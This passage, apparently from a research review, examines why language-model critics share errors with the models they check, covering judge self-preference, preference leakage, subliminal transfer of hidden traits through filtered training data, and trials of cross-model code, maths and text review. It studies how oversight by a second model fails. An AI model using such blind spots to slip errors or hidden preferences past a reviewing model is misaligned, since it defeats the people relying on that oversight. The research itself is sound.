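Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm, after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Models sold under different brand names may not be different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two, but such close agreement is hard to explain without some connection.

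The 60% figure can't replace $s$ in the formula above, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. For example, if a critic failed 30% of the questions the producer failed, and chose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it would share only 18% of the producer's errors. The share is larger if both models fail on the same questions, which they tend to do.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, marking other models' answers by comparing them with the judge's own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it counted shared wrong answers as right. The overestimate was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Each judge underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

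### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Two good models agree often simply because both are often right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a similarity measure, CAPA, that subtracts the agreement one would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

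The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities. To calculate the expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. If every question has $k$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}.$$

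The first term covers agreement on the right option, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly across the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

For example, two models might agree on 75% of four-option questions. If both are right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is $0.64+0.04/3\approx0.65$, and CAPA is about 0.28. If both are right only half the time, the expected agreement is 0.33 and CAPA is about 0.63, so the same raw agreement is much stronger evidence of similarity when the models are less accurate.

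Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. These judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

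Goel and colleagues call this pattern affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer applicants like themselves. But the judges graded answers from their own knowledge, so a mistake they shared with the model being graded would produce the same pattern without any preference for a familiar style. Shared mistakes would be the bigger worry for a system that relies on a second model to find errors, because rewriting the text in a different style wouldn't help that model notice them.

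The same study compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction. The evidence comes only from multiple-choice tests, and the results might differ for open-ended writing.

### Recent judges

The trend seems to continue in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better.

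| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Each is wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, so when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate, compared with the 98% expected from three independent judges who are each 92% accurate.

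Adding weaker open models made the panel's errors much less correlated but didn't make its verdicts better than those of the three strongest judges. A critic can differ from the producer simply because it makes many errors of its own.

Faulty labels may account for some of the high correlation. When a benchmark's label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as making the same error. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 5% of the pairs, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among their open-model judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference. The effect on judges with 92% accuracy could be much larger.

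### Three forecasters with similar errors

Forecasting partly avoids faulty answer keys, because events eventually settle the question. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 when questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training were left out. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

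The contrast is less striking than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Every forecaster's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome, which creates a correlation by itself. Imagine two forecasters who pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the questions resolve "yes", the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is

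$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.2^2}\approx0.86.$$

So 0.77 isn't proof of shared beliefs. The human range may not be comparable, because it comes from a 2014 study and not from individual forecasts on these questions.

The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Asking a second model to check such a forecast would probably not correct it, because the second model also tends to overestimate that chance.

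### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

Two models can get the same questions wrong without having learned the same falsehood. Suppose both always answer the easy half of a test correctly, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right on each question in the hard half. Each model is right on 80% of the questions overall, and on average both are wrong on 8%. That is twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across the whole test, because all their errors are on the hard questions.

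Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of proverbs, Gemma 3 27B wrongly chose near-matches 16.2 percentage points more often than wrong options picked from unrelated groups. If two models both rule out the absurd options, they will agree on a wrong answer more often than random picking predicts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this, or for differences in difficulty.

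Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much difficulty can matter. Nikhil Garg is a co-author of both this paper and the study by Kim and colleagues, and the paper reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for each model, and for each question an easiness $d_i$ and a number $a_i$ for how strongly ability affects the result. The probability of a right answer is

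$$P(\text{right})=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i),$$

where $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When every question had the same $d_i$, the models' errors were strongly correlated. When $d_i$ could vary, the correlation became much weaker, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues applied the same method to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design and training data. The correlation between them almost disappeared, then returned as the researchers added other companies' models. With only OpenAI's models to compare, the method had treated any question they all got wrong as hard. If all current models get a question wrong because they learned from the same web pages, the method would treat that question as hard too. Jo and colleagues conclude that their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

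A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the same models would help show how much of their shared error is due to hard questions. Kohli used disagreement among people, which explained 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with finer groupings. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of the open models, and the correlation among the leading judges remained 0.47. But these checks may underestimate the role of difficulty, because a question that is easy for people, or no harder than usual for weak models, can still be hard for strong ones.

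The choice of critic depends on why the models share an error. A more capable critic should help if the question is hard, but if both models learned the same error, the critic needs different training.

Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness when all the answers come from one model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

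### Where shared errors may come from

One likely source of shared errors is the public internet, which supplies much of the training data for all major models. Spiro found some evidence for this in the forecasts. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community overestimated "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points, and the models later did so by the same amount. Across five topics, the human and model biases correlated at 0.87. This pattern fits the idea that models learn common misjudgements from what people write, but five topics are very few, and the pattern disappeared in questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release.

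Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may also lead models to share errors. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors, and that this trend was stronger among post-trained models. Hossain and colleagues tested one form of post-training directly by using reinforcement learning to train three small models as judges. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training was very short, so this result is weak evidence about the far longer post-training done at large companies.

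Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share more errors than models from different families. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product descriptions, found a clearer difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In earlier studies of self-preference, judges were similarly uneven in favouring their own family.

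### Judges and the students of related models

Developers also train models on text written by other models, which can pass on both errors and style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the trained copies against one another.

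The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher judges it. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its teacher and 40% under the other judge, the average is 50%, and the 60% from its teacher is 20% above that average. The score averages this excess over both students in a pair. The table gives results for students built on Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the original teachers.

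| Judge's relation to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row matters most when choosing a critic, because the bias barely weakened over two rounds of training. A producer may therefore share the preferences of another company's critic without anyone knowing, since developers rarely disclose all their training data.

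All the large scores involved Gemini, while the score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero for both kinds of student. GPT-4o and Llama may have the same preferences. If so, neither would favour its own student over the other's, and the score would not detect the shared preferences, which are just as harmful in a critic.

The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' writing. The texts did carry distinctive traces, because a small classifier trained to tell the three kinds of student apart was 82.4% accurate. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Rewriting had similarly reduced self-preference in earlier experiments. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

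### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits can pass between models through text that shows no obvious sign of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and train a student, built on the same base model, on the rest without the instruction. Afterwards, the student often names the cat as its favourite animal.

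Subliminal learning is real but depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found that it usually disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. They saw it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and learning a small correction to them. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

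*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion. With 25,800 number lists, a student whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA correction did so 87% of the time. But other ways of restricting the training also strengthened the effect, and so did adding more lists. The effect seems to occur with full training too, but to require far more data.

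A teacher model's preference transfers most strongly to students that share its base model, and weakly or not at all to students built on a different one. In a related method called phantom transfer, the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers, and its preference can transfer to students built on other models. In that case, people and model judges can often find subtle traces of the preference in the text.

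These experiments deliberately gave the teacher a strong preference, so they don't show how much of an ordinary model's bias would spread this way. They do identify a risk when a producer and its critic share a base model and one is trained on the other's output. The critic could pick up the producer's bias even if a filter had removed every visible sign of it from the training text.

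## Review by a different model, tested against self-review

Correlated errors limit what a second model can add, but a developer with two models still needs to know whether one should review the other's work. Three trials from 2026 tested this directly by giving the same drafts to the model that wrote them and to a different model. In all three, the two models probably differed in skill as well as in origin, and either difference could explain any better result from the outside reviewer.

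### Claude and Codex as producer and reviewer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they ran through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The 116 tasks were medium and hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which checks solutions with hidden tests. The contests took place after both models' training data ended. Both companies have since released newer models.

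The reviewer received the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a complete program, either the unchanged draft or a corrected version, so it also did the reviser's job.

| Producer | Reviewer | Tasks passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
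| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

Review by either model significantly improved Codex's drafts. Claude's review led to six more solved tasks than Codex's self-review, but this difference could easily be due to chance. With the test that Xiang and colleagues used, a net difference of six tasks gives a p-value below 0.05 only if every task solved after Codex's self-review was also solved after Claude's review. On Claude's drafts, self-review was significantly better than review by Codex.

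Claude working alone passed two more tasks than the best pairing on Codex's drafts, at about half the cost. A developer with access to both models would have done best on these tasks by using Claude to write the program and skipping the review.

Codex and Claude each fixed three of Claude's ten failures. The score fell with Codex as reviewer because it broke 13 working programs, while Claude broke 3. In one case, Codex replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it always required a full program, even when the draft needed no changes. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking whether the draft needs changing.

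The paper also describes one fix in which Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing program from reading Codex's solution. It doesn't report how many fixes were of this kind, so some of the gain on Codex's drafts may have come from fixing the formatting.

The final pass rates depended far more on the reviewer than on the producer. Programs that Claude reviewed passed 91.4% or 89.7% of the time, depending on the producer, and those that Codex reviewed passed 82.8% or 84.5%. A reviewer that ignored the draft and solved the problem again would produce a similar pattern. Claude would then pass about 91% of the tasks whoever had written the draft, so the 89.7% it reached with Codex's drafts is no evidence that those drafts helped. Codex did benefit from having a draft, as it passed only 71.6% of the tasks alone.

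### More rejections but fewer repairs

In the second trial, the reviewer could only accept or reject an answer and explain why, so it couldn't replace the producer's work with its own. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model, solved 52 of 100 olympiad maths problems with numeric answers. Three models then each reviewed all 100 solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. After a rejection, Gemini received the criticism and revised its solution once.

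| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini itself | 58% | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 |

Self-review flagged the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Gemini showed the opposite of favouritism, rejecting far more of its own correct answers than the outside reviewer did.

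The harm stayed small only because Gemini kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that its review rejected. It changed the other three to wrong answers. In one of those three, the review misapplied a fact about circles through the special points of a triangle, and Gemini changed the correct answer of 17 to 7. If it had also changed the other 15 to wrong answers, its accuracy would have been 43%, well below its accuracy without any review.

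Self-review may have been too strict without being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It rejected 85% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones, a gap of 51 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 56% and 2%, a gap of 54 points. Prompting Gemini to reject an answer only when sure might therefore have removed much of the difference in false rejections, but Tanveer didn't test this.

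When the answer really was wrong, outside criticism also led to a repair more often, in 12 of 27 cases (44%) compared with 9 of 41 (22%) for self-review. The outside reviewer may have spotted mainly errors that were easy to fix, or it may have been better at the maths and given better advice. Tanveer doesn't report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b can solve alone.

Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two reviewers (p = 0.238), though only the outside reviewer improved it significantly compared with no review. The 2% rate of false rejections may also be too low, because a limit on the provider's service cut off 16 of gpt-oss-20b's 100 reviews and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this can only have lowered the number of errors the reviewer caught, but the same is true of the number of false rejections.

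All the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a note that the earlier steps were missing. Some of the false rejections may therefore have been complaints about the missing steps, and a stricter reviewer would make more such complaints.

### Two reviews of the same text

In the first two trials, each draft got one review. Song also tested whether a second review is better done by a different model, using the 30 Korean texts with 150 planted errors from the test of fresh conversations. The trial had 900 review sessions under ten conditions. Four conditions used the earlier reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the texts. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed the texts with and without the user's original request.

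| Reviewer, in a new conversation | F1, text only | F1, text and request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

None of the outside reviewers differed significantly from Claude reviewing the text alone in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three, gave no advantage over self-review.

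The results differed by kind of text, which the averages don't show. On tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four Claude conditions (17.4% to 24.5%). On code, Claude had the highest score, 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. With only ten texts of each kind and no significance tests, this is weak evidence that the better reviewer depends on the kind of text.

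#### What the second review added

Combining reviews gave a clearer result. One text-only review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two by Claude matched 64 (42.7%). The 14-percentage-point difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 distinct ones. Song again measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the shared errors by the total, and got 35/85, or 41.2%. Over all the runs, the average overlap was 46.1% for Claude with GPT-5.4, 52.2% for two reviews by Claude and 59.3% for two by GPT-5.4.

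A low index can mean that two reviewers notice different things, but it can also mean that one finds far fewer errors. If one review finds 30 errors and another finds 15 of those same errors, the index is only 50%, even though the second review added nothing. Claude's overlap was lowest, at 36.5%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reviewer that found the fewest errors.

Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to find the same errors. One found 56 of the planted errors and the other found 64. If their reviews had been independent, they would have had about 24 errors in common and found about 96 between them. They actually had 35 in common and found 85 between them, probably because some of the errors were easy for both models and others were hard for both.

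GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer explains much of the mixed pair's advantage. In the run behind the main result, a single review by GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors, as many as two reviews by Claude did. Comparing the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 is therefore a better test of whether using different models helps. On the 29 texts without a failed session, the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair matched 56.6%. The 4.1-point difference was not significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3). Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the mixed pair's total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

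#### Doubts about the records

Song reports several problems with the data. The records of the outside reviews include the requested model, time and duration of each call, but the records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, because the session that ran the reviews copied the findings into files. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song left out 14 failed calls to outside models, in addition to the run of self-reviews excluded from the earlier comparison. The remaining records of Claude's reviews are unverified.

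The outside results have a weakness too, because GPT-5.4 might have had access to the list of planted errors. It ran inside a tool that can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. However, none of GPT-5.4's findings mentioned the list.

The language of the reviews may also have favoured the mixed pair. In the run used for the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the Korean keyword matching may have missed some of the errors they identified. That run was also among those more favourable to the mixed pair. Across all the runs, mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude-only pairs matched 30.0% to 42.7%.

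Song tried the same comparison on published error reports from an older benchmark, ReaLMistake. The mixed pair caught 0.5 points more of the faulty answers than two self-reviews, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. That test used models from early 2024 and required them only to judge whether an answer contained an error, so it is weak evidence for or against the main result.

### Skill or independence?

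The programming trial allows a rough estimate of how much difference itself contributes, because each model both wrote and reviewed. Suppose that a pair's pass rate is the sum of a contribution from the producer, a contribution from the reviewer, and a bonus $\delta$ that applies only when the two are different models. Writing $P_{XY}$ for the pass rate when $X$ writes and $Y$ reviews, with $C$ for Claude and $G$ for Codex,

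$$\delta=\frac{(P_{CG}+P_{GC})-(P_{CC}+P_{GG})}{2}.$$

The average difference between the mixed and self-reviewing pairs is $\frac{(82.8+89.7)-(91.4+84.5)}{2}=-1.7$ points. Each model writes once and reviews once in both brackets, so their skills cancel out. The mixed pairs did slightly worse, but the difference is only four passes in 232, which could easily be chance. Claude's drafts also contained few failures for any reviewer to fix. Still, the trial gives no support to the idea that a reviewer helps simply by being a different model.

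The other two trials can't provide such an estimate because only one model produced the work in each. If gpt-oss-20b had also solved the olympiad problems, and both models had reviewed its solutions, the comparison would show whether Gemini is a poor reviewer in general or only of its own work. Song's trial would likewise have needed texts written by GPT-5.4.

*A-ProS* (2026) tested three critics with two producers on problems from the world finals of a programming contest. DeepSeek-R1 was the best critic for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, followed by Llama-3.3-70B and then Codestral, a model specialised in code. The order might have differed between the producers if the pairing of particular models mattered a great deal. The choice of critic affected seven problems for GPT-4 and five for GPT-5. All three critics were different models from the producers, so the results show that a critic's skill matters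 but not whether its independence does too.

#### A larger comparison

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for independence. In the study, 37 open-weight models solved problems from nine collections and judged whether solutions were right. The solutions came from the judge itself, other models in its family, or models in other families.

Their measure assumes a system that keeps drawing new answers until the judge accepts one. If the producer is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, then the accepted answers are right more often than the producer's answers by

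$$\text{gain}=\frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}-a.$$

For the strongest reasoning models, review across families brought the largest gain, review within a family brought a smaller one, and self-review brought close to none. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. When the two models came from different families, the reviewer also accepted more wrong answers if their solutions were more similar.

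These comparisons do not hold the producer's skill constant. When a strong model reviews models from other families, it is usually reviewing a weaker producer than itself. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the producer is right half the time, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by $0.45/0.60-0.5$, or 25 points. If the producer is right 90% of the time, the same judge adds only 6 points. A weaker producer also fails on easier problems, where a strong judge can spot errors more readily. Differences in skill may also confound the similarity result, because models of similar ability may write similar solutions.

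Lu and colleagues offer another reason why self-review adds so little for reasoning models. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of solutions by DeepSeek's models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A reasoning model that reviews its own solution may therefore repeat checks it has already made. Xiang and colleagues explain Claude's results similarly, noting that Claude took more than twice as long as Codex to write its drafts.

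Gains were also larger on maths and logic problems than on factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

#### Critics judging their own reasoning about sound

In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. The benchmark contains 3,872 chains of reasoning by six models, and about 41% of the 23,497 steps are wrong. Two other models labelled the steps, and people checked a sample of the labels the two models agreed on and most of those they disagreed on. Eleven critics then marked each step as right or wrong.

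Six of the critics had also written some of the reasoning chains under review. Four of them scored lower on their own chains than on other models' chains, and two scored higher. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open critics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model reviewing its own chain is less able to reject a flawed assumption it has already made.

The difficulty of the chains could produce the same pattern. A strong model's wrong steps may be subtle and hard for every critic to spot, while a weak model's may be obvious even to the weak model. Phi-4-Multimodal, which was poor at both answering and judging, was one of the two models that did better on their own chains. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing each critic's score on its own chains with other critics' scores on the same chains.

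Sometimes neither a more skilled reviewer nor a different one is likely to help much. In the recent coding test by Cuadron and Gupta, all five reviewers judged code without knowing who had written it, and their verdicts were right only 53% of the time overall. The experimenters also gave the agents a reliable message that a change had failed the hidden tests, with no criticism or explanation of how it had failed. The agents then repaired between a tenth and a third of the failures. When they got this message after every failed request, 59% of 20-request projects ended with all tests passing, up from 51% without it.

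### Debates among different models

In a debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a majority vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) says that, among the explanations reported for gains from debate, the use of different models has the most consistently positive results. It also says that debate should be compared with a simple vote that uses the same amount of computation.

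Without such a comparison, a mixed team can look better than it is. *PACE* (2026) re-examined a system that sends each turn of a debate to either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random. In all four designs tested, the mixed debate beat the average of the two single-model debates, but in one it did worse than the better model debating copies of itself. The study mainly compared the debates with a single answer from each model, averaged over the two, so it couldn't show whether a vote over several answers would have done as well.

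*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found a less favourable result with small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mixed teams only occasionally beat the best team made up of copies of one model.

A team can gain more from debate than another team and still end up less accurate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained small models to debate and then combined them into teams of five. The team that mixed Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models gained the most from debating, an average of 5.0 points over four tests. But the most accurate team after the debate, at 56.9%, used only versions of one Qwen3 model. A team with weaker members may gain more because it has more mistakes to correct.

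Mixing models doesn't preserve variety in open-ended work either. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), five small models from different families produced ideas. On one task, debate scored higher than voting on quality (85.6 versus 79.2) but lower on diversity (3.29 versus 3.41). On a second task, diversity fell from 2.89 to 2.63. The models became more alike as they read each other's answers.

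### Removing the names from a debate

One reason for such convergence may be that models defer to an answer labelled as someone else's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured this with five copies of the same model, each of which saw its own earlier answer and one other copy's. When the two answers differed, the researchers recorded whether the copy adopted the other answer or kept its own. Let $\Delta$ be the rate of adopting minus the rate of keeping. They model it as

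$$\Delta=\frac{(\alpha_{other}-\alpha_{own})+(w_{other}-w_{own})}{N},$$

where each $\alpha$ is the model's prior confidence in an answer, each $w$ is the extra weight it gives to an answer because of its source, and $N$ is the total of all these amounts. Since the copies are identical, neither answer should seem better on average, and the first bracket should average out to about zero. A large $\Delta$ is then a sign that the label matters. Removing the labels should make the two weights equal, so the resulting change in $\Delta$ measures the effect of the label.

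Labels pushed the model towards the other copy's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test, and towards its own in the other two, both with Mistral-7B. The effect was strongest for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. With labels, it adopted the other answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, so $\Delta$ was 0.608. Without labels, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%, and $\Delta$ fell to 0.024.

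This fits the earlier experiment in which Gemma kept its visible answer when nothing challenged it but gave too much weight to advice that disagreed. It also suggests why an outside critic can do damage, since a producer may accept a wrong objection merely because it comes from another source. Gemini rejected most of the wrong objections in the olympiad trial, though perhaps models accept a written objection less readily than a complete rival answer.

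For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, removing the labels made the model 64.3% less likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in most other cases. Among identical copies of a model, a copy with the right answer should face a wrong answer as often as the reverse, so hiding the labels makes the revised answers more accurate only if the rate of giving up right answers falls by more percentage points than the rate of correcting wrong ones. The 64.3% and 14.9% figures are relative changes, and they don't show how much the accuracy of the final vote would improve.

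### Disguising the author's style

A judge may recognise its own answer by its style, even without a name on it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* tested whether changing a few words could hide the judge's authorship. Each judge read a long passage, a multiple-choice question, and two answers with short explanations, where its own answer was wrong and another model's was right. A third model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

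This made the judges somewhat better at choosing the rival's right answer. Accuracy rose from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2, from 28.3% to 31.4% for gpt-oss-20b and from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small. People rated the two versions as equally good, so the changed wording didn't seem to make the explanations worse. The swap had much less effect on judges that hadn't written either answer. But most of the wrong choices remained. When the researchers also counted cases in which the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for the other three, by as much as 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

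A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. Each judge rewrote the rival's explanation in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. The judges then identified their own answers more accurately and preferred their own wrong answers more often. With no difference in style, they seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with.

In the earlier test, by contrast, self-preference fell after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers. The type of question may explain the difference. Here, each answer still named one of four options, so a judge that had picked the wrong option could recognise that option however the explanation was worded.

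Telling a critic to look for errors may help it find them more than concealing the author does. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models wrote nearly 10,000 reviews of scientific papers, some with planted errors. The identity of the human authors hardly affected the scores. Adding one sentence telling the models to verify the content roughly doubled the share of planted errors they found, though that share was small to begin with.

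## Critics built or trained as separate components

Developers who build a critic into a product usually also give it tools to run the work it reviews, criteria for grading that work, or training on already identified errors. Any of these could help more than making the critic separate.

### An evaluator that uses the finished program

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system that builds a complete application from a request of one to four sentences. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator (the producer) writes the program, and an evaluator (the critic) tests it. The first version ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents communicated through files.

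The work proceeds in stages. Before each one, the generator proposes what to build and how to check it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. One stage, which covered the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. After the generator builds a stage, the evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application's features as a user would. It also checks the database. It grades the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the stage fails and the generator gets a detailed report. This feedback is external because it comes from running the application, which can reveal faults that reading the code may miss, such as a button that does nothing.

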